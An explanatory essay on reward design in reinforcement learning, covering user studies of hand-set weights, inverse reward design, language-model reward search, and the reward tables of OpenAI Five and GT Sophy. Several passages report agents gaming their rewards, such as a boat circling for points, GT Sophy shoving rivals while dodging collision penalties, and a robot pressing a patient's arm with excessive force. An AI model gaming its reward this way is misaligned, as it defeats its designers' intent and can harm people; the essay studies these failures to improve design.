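When the food is close, going for it earns more than staying at the water and drinking at every step. When the food is nine steps away, the trip earns less, even in the table, which assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the way. On a nine-step walk, the agent gets thirsty about 61 percent of the time and has to turn back. Counting failed trips, and ignoring discounting and the time limit, going for food earns about 0.62 points per step at the short distance and 0.39 at the long one. Staying at the water earns 0.5 at either distance.

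If P23's other three numbers stay the same, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty has to be below about 0.66 at three steps and below about 0.32 at nine. P23 chose 0.5, which is low enough at three steps but too high at nine. The same kind of failure occurred in the boat race, where a finishing bonus that was large enough on a short track was too small on a longer one.

The participants could easily have missed this. Each time they trained an agent, the program placed the food and water in two random corners and kept them there for that agent. Of the 12 possible placements, 8 use adjacent corners. Someone who tested a reward function with only one agent therefore had a two-in-three chance of never seeing how it performed with the food and water in opposite corners.

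### Judging states one at a time

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and found that 83 percent chose values by judging how good it was to be in each state. Participant P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting reward gives 0.3 points for each step at the water and subtracts 1 point for each step spent walking back thirsty. Its optimal policy is to keep drinking indefinitely.

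Only about 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards add up when the agent stays in a state or keeps returning to it. Booth and colleagues think the invalid rewards resulted mainly from neglecting this accumulation.

The explanation is plausible, but understanding the problem wasn't always enough to avoid it. P23, one of the participants who considered accumulation, remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues give for P23 has this fault. P23 presumably saw that the reward encouraged staying at the water, but not how large that incentive was at the longer distance. The paper doesn't report whether participants who considered accumulation wrote valid rewards more often than the others, which would test the explanation more directly.

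Almost everyone (97 percent) added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn the task from the true measure alone. Shaping isn't necessarily harmful here. For a version of the task that never ends, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. This gives the agent a slight reason to drink, but the agent still loses points if it stays at the water. P23 and P25 instead gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty.

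Knox, a co-author of the study, asks in his lecture slides whether the word "reward" is harming reward design. In everyday use, people give a reward for something good, which may encourage designers to rate each state separately. He recommends comparing whole runs instead. With food and water at opposite corners, P23's reward gives about 100 points for staying at the water for 200 steps and about 77 for repeatedly going for food. A designer who worked out both totals would see, before training an agent, that staying at the water scores higher.

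### Rewards tuned to one way of learning

Participants also chose a training algorithm and its settings, such as the discount factor and learning rate. Booth and colleagues tested whether people had overfit their reward functions to these choices, so that the rewards worked less well with other algorithms or settings. They retrained agents on every reward function each person had tried, using three standard algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) with fixed settings. They counted a person's final choice as overfit if an earlier attempt did much better with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at adjacent corners, 15 had overfit.

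P20 is the most striking case. A DDQN agent trained on an early attempt, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] (in the table's order), was fed for about 28 steps per episode, averaged over training. With the reward P20 eventually submitted, [−5, 15, 5, 100], the average was about 0.2. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is fairly similar to the earlier attempt. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can make a neural network's training unstable if the learning rate stays the same. Much of the difference in fed time may therefore come from the size of the rewards and not from their relative weights.

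The figure of 15 out of 22 probably overstates how badly people chose. "Much better" meant an average of at least four more fed steps per 200-step episode, and an earlier attempt counted if it passed that threshold with just one of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged performance over all three algorithms, they counted 11 of 24 people as having overfit. The researchers had also offered a bonus for the best agents trained with each participant's own algorithm and settings, so it was reasonable to tune a reward to that algorithm. Such tuning is still a problem for anyone who later reuses the reward with another algorithm.

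A larger computer experiment removed the human designers and tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores a separate value for each action in each state. Booth and colleagues ranked the reward functions by how long agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones:

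| Change in setting | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A value of 0.07 means that a reward function that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 also beats it at 0.8 only about 54 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. For example, with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents stayed fed for about 47 steps per episode at 0.8 but only about 6 at 0.99.

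These correlations cover thousands of reward functions, many of which no designer would choose, and random variation between training runs also lowers them. They don't show that every good reward stops working when a setting changes. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In 1,000 further runs at each setting, it did about as well as the reward that had ranked first at 0.5, and better than the one that had ranked first at 0.8. This reward ignores thirst. It is the true measure multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted at every step, which doesn't change the best policy when every episode has the same length. It did less well at a higher learning rate, where it kept agents fed for about 27 steps per episode, compared with about 38 for the best reward at that setting.

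The ranking of reward functions also depended on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues used four algorithms to train agents on 107 reward functions that participants had tried and that were valid in easy placements. For most pairs of algorithms, the two rankings were unrelated. The rankings from PPO and A2C agreed most, with a $\tau$ of 0.25, and the true measure was the best reward for both.

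One of the most extreme differences between algorithms shrank in repeat runs. In the first ten runs, DDQN agents trained with the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] stayed fed for about 46 steps per episode, and A2C agents for almost none. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference is still large, but choosing the most extreme case out of many had exaggerated it.

Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Knox similarly recommends keeping shaping in a separate function and plotting the true and shaped returns side by side during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the designer can see that the agent is collecting intermediate rewards at the expense of the task.

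All this evidence comes from one small domain with a known measure of success. Most of the participants were students, including seven undergraduates, and they had only an hour. More experienced engineers with more time might do better. But a real task usually has more than four numbers to set, and its designer may not have a correct measure to check them against.

### Giving designers a score for their weights

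Later studies tested whether designers do better with feedback on how their reward ranks whole runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of runs with the ranking by return. If there are no ties, it is

$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

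Suppose a reward gives 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs that these four options form, so the reward's score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

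Muslimani and colleagues showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which one in each pair would better satisfy an expert's preferences. The functions came from Booth and colleagues' participants or were rescaled versions of theirs. When the practitioners saw only the numbers, they chose the reward that produced better agents 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the alignment score, they were right 93 percent of the time, or 95 percent if they also saw a chart comparing the rankings.

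This supports the earlier finding that experts struggle to predict behaviour from reward values, but it isn't an independent replication, since Booth and Knox are among the authors and the task is again Hungry Thirsty. The improvement is also less surprising because the researchers generated the supposed expert's ranking from the true measure of success, so the score gave participants a strong hint about which reward was better.

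In a harder test, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set weights from scratch. They set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent must land a craft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips and marked the better run in each pair. All participants could see the return their weights gave to each run, and six also saw an alignment score, updated after every change, that measured how well their weights agreed with the researcher's choices. None trained an agent during the session, because that would have taken too long.

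The researchers then trained agents on the final weights. Agents trained on weights chosen with the alignment score landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for weights chosen without it. The groups were very small, and results varied widely within them. The 20 percent average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which would result if one person's weights almost always worked and the other four people's almost never did.

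Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight features are sufficient for the task, so participants only had to find the right weights. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and about 50 times without it. Even with the score, many landings failed. In response, the researchers developed a method that learns a reward directly from the comparisons, without anyone setting weights by hand.

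### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on simulated robot tasks. Typically, a language model reads a description of the task and the environment and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains agents on them, keeps the most successful reward and asks the model to improve it. In one example, a method called Eureka wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a robot arm. Training on the best one gave a success rate of 89 percent, and training on the worst gave 0 percent.

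Most of these reward functions are weighted sums, and in later rounds the models mainly adjust the weights. The paper finds that each extra round helps less, and suggests this is because the models rarely change the structure much. Some newer methods push the model to try reward functions that differ more from earlier ones.

The researchers also tested 30 changes to the design process, such as giving the language model a summary of earlier results or a longer history of its attempts. Only four clearly helped across the tasks and methods they tried. But one combination of simple changes, tuned on four robot-arm tasks, also worked well on other tasks. The language model still wrote new reward functions for each task, so the experiments show that the procedure for finding a reward carried over, but not that one set of weights works on every task. The experiments also didn't include Hungry Thirsty,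 so they don't show whether language models make P25's mistake less often than people do.

Automating the search for weights also doesn't remove the need for a correct measure of success. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated how well they completed the task and how natural their behaviour looked. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much. If a language model uses this benchmark score to search for weights, the score won't steer it towards normal walking.

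Two raters from the research team are too few to settle what counts as natural movement, but some failures are clear whatever the raters' taste. One robot learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's main reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The robot scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward based on human preferences. A designer could include this reward when choosing between candidate reward functions, but would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

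## Experiments: setting weights that hold in many environments

Testing weights in several environments helps a designer avoid ones that work in only one, but it makes the choice harder. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) describe how a change that corrects a robot's behaviour in one environment usually breaks it in another, so the designer has to start tuning again. In one of their examples, a robot arm in a home should stay clear of furniture, leave more room around fragile objects, and keep a comfortable distance from people, especially their heads. If the arm passes too close to a vase in one room, the designer can raise the penalty for being near vases, but in another room the higher penalty may push the arm towards somebody's head.

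Several methods try to get round this problem by working out what the designer probably wants, instead of taking the numbers literally.

### Weights as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers choose weights with particular environments in mind. The weights are good evidence of what the designer wants in those environments, but may be no evidence of how the designer values things those environments didn't contain.

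Let $w^*$ be the true weights, which the designer can't write down directly, and let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer writes for a training environment $\tilde{M}$. The method assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true weights:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big).$$

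Here $\xi$ is a run, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists how much of each feature the run contains, such as the number of steps on grass. The expectation is the average true return of the runs that the written weights produce. The number $\beta$ is the designer's assumed reliability. At $\beta = 0$ the designer picks weights at random, and at a large $\beta$ the designer almost always picks the best ones. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

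$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\,P(w^*).$$

For example, suppose a robot can reach its target in six steps over dirt or four steps over grass, and it loses 1 point per step. The designer writes weights that send it over the dirt. The designer may dislike grass and want to subtract another 1.5 points for each step on it, or may not mind grass. In the first case, the dirt route is truly worth −6 and the grass route −10. In the second, they are worth −6 and −4. For simplicity, let $\beta = 1$ and let the designer choose only between weights that select the dirt and weights that select the grass. A designer who dislikes grass would choose the dirt 98 percent of the time, and one who doesn't mind it would do so 12 percent of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the designer's choice raises the probability that the designer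 dislikes grass to 89 percent.

The list of features can also include lava, which the training map doesn't contain. Lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 all produce the same behaviour on that map, so they fit the evidence equally well. The program therefore can't infer the lava weight, even if the designer set it to zero.

### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about lava makes no difference if the robot plans with the average weight. Suppose a new map has an eight-step route over dirt and a four-step shortcut that includes two steps on lava. If −10, 0 and 10 are equally likely, the average lava weight is zero, so the shortcut scores −4 on average and beats the dirt route's −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the run with the best worst-case score:

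$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi),$$

where the $w_i$ are samples of what the true weights might be. In the worst case the shortcut scores −24, so the robot takes the dirt route.

In this calculation, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better, probably because no single sample then had to assign a low reward to every kind of terrain at once. The worst case also depends on a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which run looks safest. The average behaviour in training was the best reference point in the researchers' tests, though they suspect this depends on the situation.

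The main experiment used a small grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test map also had 5 percent lava. The researchers counted the runs that entered lava. When the robot had an indicator for each kind of terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, but a robot that took the weights literally did not.

A harder version had no lava indicator. Each type of terrain produced 50 noisy measurements, and the researchers fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target cells, so its value on lava was more or less arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava. All the methods did much worse when the reward came from a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

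Another version is closer to the boat race. In training, two sensors classified every cell the same way, so a designer could put the weight on either one. At test time, one sensor classified some cells as the target while the other classified them as grass. The cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors classified as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a racing game in which points and winning go together when the designer chooses the reward, but not afterwards. A cautious boat would avoid a route that scores well only if points are what matters, but its reward function would also need a term for winning.

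Caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things along with bad ones. If the true lava weight in the example were 10, the shortcut would be worth 16 points, and the robot would still take the dirt route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be the key to solving this problem.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for a program to learn what its designer wants by asking her to choose between reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice wants a program to buy cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop one, without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program can infer from her final weights only that the $7 flight is best. It therefore asks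 her to choose between two reward functions that would lead it to buy worse flights, the first an overnight flight for $6 and the second a daytime flight for $8. She chooses the second, and the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

In simulations, asking as few as five small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. The designers were computer models, so the result doesn't show how well people would answer.

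### Separate weights for each environment

Ratner and colleagues use the same kind of inference to make the designer's job easier. The designer sets weights for one environment at a time and doesn't have to make them agree. If $\tilde{w}_i$ are the weights for environment $\tilde{M}_i$, the program combines them by multiplying their likelihoods:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(w^*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w^*, \tilde{M}_i).$$

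Averaging the weights wouldn't work. Suppose one room contains a table and a vase, and the designer sets −1 for the table, −5 for the vase and 0 for people. Another room contains a table and a person, and the designer sets −1 for the table, 0 for vases and −8 for people. Averaging would halve the penalties for vases and people, because each gets a zero in the room where it doesn't appear. The program ignores those zeros, since changing them wouldn't change the arm's behaviour in the rooms where they were set.

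In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for a grid with several types of terrain. Each person set weights for the same five training environments in two ways, separately for each environment and as a single set for all five. The researchers then measured regret in 100 randomly generated test environments. Setting separate weights took less time and led to lower regret, and participants rated it much easier (5.49 on average, compared with 2.35).

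In the second study, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm, one each for its closeness to a person's head, a person's torso, a vase and a table. The results were similar to those of the first study. Across both studies, setting separate weights took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret on average.

Inference alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ratner and colleagues also applied inference to the weights people had set for all the environments together. This lowered regret in the grid study, but weights set separately for each environment still did significantly better, both there and with the arm.

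The participants had an easier task than most designers. The researchers showed them the path that the hidden true weights produced and asked them to reproduce it, so they didn't have to decide what the robot should do. A planning program also computed the robot's path directly from the weights they chose. A designer on a real project might have to wait hours for an agent to train and then work out whether the weights or the training had caused a failure.

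### When separate weights stop helping

Three follow-up studies on the grid, with 80 people each, varied the training environments. Setting separate weights still took 25.7 percent less time and led to 43.6 percent less regret on average, but the advantage depended on the conditions.

The difference between the two methods was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. The methods performed about the same with all five, because the designer had to balance every weight in every environment anyway, and with only two, when the choice was easy either way. Only 20 people used each set of environments, and the differences in time and regret were not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, although the overall pattern matched the researchers' prediction.

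The original studies used five environments. With three, seven or nine, the difference in time was no longer significant, but separate weights still led to lower regret.

The remaining follow-up varied how many weights would produce the right path in each environment. When few would, setting weights separately for each environment was almost as hard as setting them for all environments together, and the improvement in regret was no longer significant. However, both methods led to lower regret in these harder environments than in easier ones. When few weights work, a designer who finds one that does has probably come close to the true weights. When almost any weights work, tuning is quick, but the designer doesn't learn much about which weights will work elsewhere.

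### Searching for environments that expose a fault

It therefore makes sense to choose training environments for what they can reveal. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program does this while the designer is still working. After each revision, it estimates which true weights are still plausible. It then samples 64 candidate environments and scores each candidate $M$ by how much it expects the designer's response to reduce its uncertainty:

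$$\text{score}(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{the designer's response to } M)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when more weights remain plausible. If all the plausible weights produce the same path in an environment, the designer's response there won't rule any of them out. The program proposes the environment with the highest score, the designer revises the weights so that they work there, and the process repeats.

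The researchers tested this on a simplified driving task in which a car must merge into the left lane, past two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted terms, including speed, steering effort and closeness to other cars. The task had about 274,000 possible development environments, far too many for a person to check. In comparison runs, the researchers chose environments at random or chose the most crowded ones.

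With simulated designers, the search led to lower regret than either alternative. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. For example, the current weights made the car crash on a road with only two other vehicles. Crowded roads often revealed nothing new, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them.

He and Dragan then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their institution, who used each method to revise weights over four rounds. Nobody knew the true weights, so the researchers counted violations such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The search led to the fewest violations on average. It also found cases where the car narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any rules, which a search for violations would have overlooked.

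Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show theoretically in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited human feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. When they chose environments that ruled out different possible rewards, regret in new environments was lower than when they spread the same amount of feedback evenly.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) identifies potential-based shaping as one source of the ambiguity, because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged and so doesn't show up in demonstrations. Whether rewards for actions amount to such shaping depends on where the actions lead, so an environment with different transition rules can reveal a difference that was hidden in the original. The paper cites earlier results that two sufficiently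 different environments can be enough. In its own experiments, choosing environments actively required up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

### Tuning a reward on validation environments

The robots in these studies make a new plan for each environment, using the same weights. But a trained policy may have to work in new environments without further training. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, look for a reward that produces a policy that works in new environments after training in only one.

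Their method, GERS, has two nested loops, like BARFI. The inner loop trains an agent on the original reward plus a weighted sum of the agent's observations and actions. The outer loop is an evolutionary search that runs for up to 100 rounds and tries 60 sets of weights in each. It scores each resulting policy on the original reward in 25 validation environments, then favours weights similar to those that scored well. The best policy becomes the starting point for the next round. GERS isn't strictly reweighting, because it adds new terms to the reward.

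The tasks were simulated robots. Training used normal physics, while the validation and test environments multiplied two physical properties, such as body mass and floor friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3. One comparison was ordinary training in the single environment. The other was domain randomisation, which trained an agent directly on all 26 training and validation environments. The average scores in 100 new test environments were:

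| Task | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS scored higher than ordinary training on every task and did about as well as domain randomisation overall. It could be useful when a developer can get a score from a client's system but can't see what the agent did there.

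None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. No result could have passed, because the researchers ran each method only five times, and with so few runs the smallest p-value their test can give is about 0.008, above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. On InvertedPendulum and Hopper, the comparison with ordinary training gave this smallest possible p-value, which means every GERS run beat every ordinary run.

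A more serious problem is that the shaping may not have caused the improvement. GERS picks the best of 60 policies in each round by their validation scores, so it could find a more robust policy even if the added reward did nothing. A full search also uses about 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for ordinary training. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat the search with the original reward, which would separate the two explanations. They also report that the search never settled on particular weights, so the experiment is better evidence for the final policies than for any set of weights.

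### Features that nobody has listed

Inverse reward design and the methods built on it can only infer weights for features that someone has supplied. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would be close to the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues add that if a supplied feature is absent from the training environment, their questions can't reveal its weight.

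A search for informative environments can also miss features that the reward omits. It selects environments where plausible weights lead to different behavior, and an omitted feature has no weight to vary. If a boat's reward has no term for collisions, the search will not favor a track because collisions are the main problem there. A designer who happens to see a collision can still add the term, and He and Dragan describe how the program would then reinterpret all the earlier weights with the new feature included.

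Even a good list of features may not be enough. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote reward functions for a racing game. Changing the weights could make nearly all of them, including ones that had performed poorly, agree almost perfectly with a reward that worked well. But when the researchers reweighted two poor reward functions and trained new agents, the reweighting was "not always sufficient".

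There may also be no single set of weights that is best in every environment. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents in six versions of Hopper. An agent trained on one fixed reward did much worse, even when scored by that reward, than policies trained for various other trade-offs. The comparison favoured those policies because the researchers used the best one for each environment. Still, the best policies for different environments corresponded to different weights, even though the goal was always to move forward.

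### Designers who make the same mistake everywhere

The inference also relies on the designer being nearly right in each training environment. In the example with dirt and grass, suppose a designer who dislikes grass mistakenly writes weights that send the robot over it. At $\beta = 1$, the program then assigns a 98 percent probability to the designer not minding grass. At $\beta = 0.25$, it assigns only 70 percent, but correct weights also raise the probability that the designer dislikes grass to only 66 percent, compared with 89 percent at $\beta = 1$.

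Combining several environments helps if the designer's mistakes in them are unrelated. If the designer makes the same mistake in five environments like this one, the program counts it as five separate pieces of evidence and assigns more than 98 percent probability to the wrong answer, even at $\beta = 0.25$. The designers in Hungry Thirsty often made consistent mistakes like this because they judged each state separately. A designer can catch some of these mistakes by watching the robot, as Ratner and colleagues' participants could, if the mistakes affect what the robot does in training.

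Simulated designers are a weak test of this assumption. Mindermann and colleagues, for example, used the same value of $\beta$ to generate the designer's answers and to interpret them, so the program had an exact model of how often the designer would be wrong.

### Environments outside the search

The test environments in these studies mostly resembled the ones used to choose the weights. He and Dragan even drew the other cars' positions from a narrower range in their test environments than in the environments they searched. They caution that the robot may fail in unanticipated ways if the environments after deployment are drastically different. The GERS policies generally still worked when one of the two physical properties went beyond the validation range, but their scores fell sharply when both did.

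In the example of the boat in the lagoon, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a search limited to tracks of up to 300 steps would find none where a finishing bonus of 200 is too small, but a 1,000-step track needs a bonus more than a thousand times as large.

Worst-case planning wouldn't necessarily help. If the program treats the reward for circling as known and any bonus above 193 (the minimum for 300 steps) as plausible, the worst case on the long track is a bonus of about 193. Discounting reduces that to less than a hundredth of a point at the start, far less than the reward for circling, so the boat stays in the lagoon.

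## Reports from practice: games, driving and language models

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, so by the calculation used for the lagoon, a reward for winning should count for almost nothing through most of the game. Two teams of five heroes fight until one team destroys the main building in the other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. The system ran five copies of one neural network, one for each hero.

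### OpenAI Five

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the full list of rewards. These are some of them:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | One hero |
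| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | One hero |

Destroying a barracks earns more points than winning, and early in the game a hero can also earn 5 points by gaining about 833 gold. Killing an enemy brings gold and experience, which already earn many points, and the separate penalty for the kill reduces that total. Anyone who looked only at the penalty would misjudge the agent's incentives.

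Several adjustments limited the influence of the intermediate rewards. One subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Berner and colleagues did this because only one team can win, but it also removes a possible incentive to collect intermediate rewards without trying to win. If both teams collect gold at the same pace and never attack, neither gains any net reward from it.

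Another adjustment multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that, without this decay, the later stages would produce most of the reward and the agent would neglect the opening. The decay also makes winning relatively more valuable. After 40 minutes, a barracks is worth about 0.8 points, while a win is still worth 5. The decay also limits what a team can gain by dragging the game out. If a team earned points at a constant rate before the decay was applied, even an endless game would give it less than 20 minutes' worth of undecayed points. The real limit is higher because stronger heroes earn faster.

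A setting called team spirit controlled how much the five heroes shared their rewards. At 0, each hero kept its own rewards, and at 1, all rewards were split equally. The researchers wanted heroes to act for the whole team, but they found that a lower setting gave each hero clearer feedback early in training.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping and say that its guarantee, that the optimal policy stays the same, doesn't apply. The weights could therefore have favoured a policy that wins less often. They probably worked because winning mostly requires collecting gold and experience and destroying buildings, much as winning at Pac-Man mostly requires eating pellets.

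In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the intermediate rewards and kept only those for winning and losing. The agents learned far more slowly but eventually beat a scripted opponent consistently. They reached 155 on a skill scale where that opponent scores about 100 and the version that beat the champions scored 254. The researchers also changed the discount factor, lengthening the agent's horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, so the experiment didn't test the reward weights alone. At the shorter horizon, a win ten minutes away is worth about 0.18 points, the same as 30 gold.

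The team chose the weights at the start of the project, based on its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor tweaks when the publisher released new versions with different rules. This is some evidence that the weights could work despite changes in the environment, although the agents also kept training after each change.

*Gym-μRTS* (2021) presents a small strategy game for research. Its agents earn 10 points for winning, 4 for each combat unit they produce and 1 for each valid attack. Three combat units are therefore worth more than a win, and the paper acknowledges that agents can earn more from such intermediate rewards than from winning outright. Making a win worth 1,000 points might address this, but the paper avoids very large rewards for winning because, anecdotally, they can make the learning algorithm perform worse.

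### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI trained Gran Turismo Sophy, or GT Sophy, to race in a PlayStation game. In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe a reward whose main term is progress, with no term for winning or even finishing. Progress is the distance gained along the centre line of the track since the last decision, a tenth of a second earlier. Driving backwards loses the points earned by driving the same distance forwards, so the agent can't gain any by going back and forth.

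A finishing bonus would have had little effect because, with the team's discount factor of 0.9896 and ten decisions per second, a reward one minute away keeps only 0.2 percent of its value. Rewarding progress works in racing because the task is to get around the track quickly.

The other terms deal with ways of gaining distance that the designers didn't want. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* gives cutting corners as an example of a loophole. The agent therefore earned no progress points while off the course and received a penalty that grew with its speed. When the researchers removed only that penalty, the share of laps within the course limits fell from 98 to 90 percent, and laps became about 0.6 seconds slower.

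Rewarding progress wasn't enough to make the agent race. It learned to follow a fast opponent and collect progress points without risking a collision. The designers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. The equal penalty kept the agent from earning points by repeatedly letting a car past and overtaking it again, much as the bicycle had earned points by riding in circles.

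It was much harder to find the right penalty for collisions. Human stewards decide who is to blame for contact in these races, and their rules are ambiguous. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes what the team tried:

- With a penalty for every collision, the agent was sometimes too cautious and gave way when opponents approached.
- With a very large penalty, it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.
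- With penalties only for collisions that seemed to be its own fault, it found ways to hit opponents without triggering a penalty. In a test about a week before the July event, it pushed other cars out of the way, and the team heard that such driving would get it thrown out.
- With a small penalty for any collision and larger ones for especially bad collisions, it raced acceptably. In the July event, the four agents received two collision penalties and one warning, and the human drivers received one penalty.

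The final version combines a simple measurement that is hard to evade with selective measurements that are closer to what the designers wanted. The team used the selective measurements to punish the worst driving, because a large penalty for every collision could have made the agent timid again.

The final version still penalized every collision, as the first had, but the agent no longer avoided other cars. Sony AI credits the agent's better driving and a better mix of training opponents. Suppose that overtaking earns 5 points and a collision loses 100. If the agent causes a collision in one attempt out of ten, overtaking loses 5 points on average, so the agent does best to stay behind. If it causes a collision in only one attempt out of fifty, overtaking gains 3 points on average. So a collision penalty that is too high early in training can be right once the agent drives better.

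The choice of training opponents mattered for a similar reason. Agents that trained against aggressive cars learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers, which were less varied, caused many collisions when they later raced GT Sophy.

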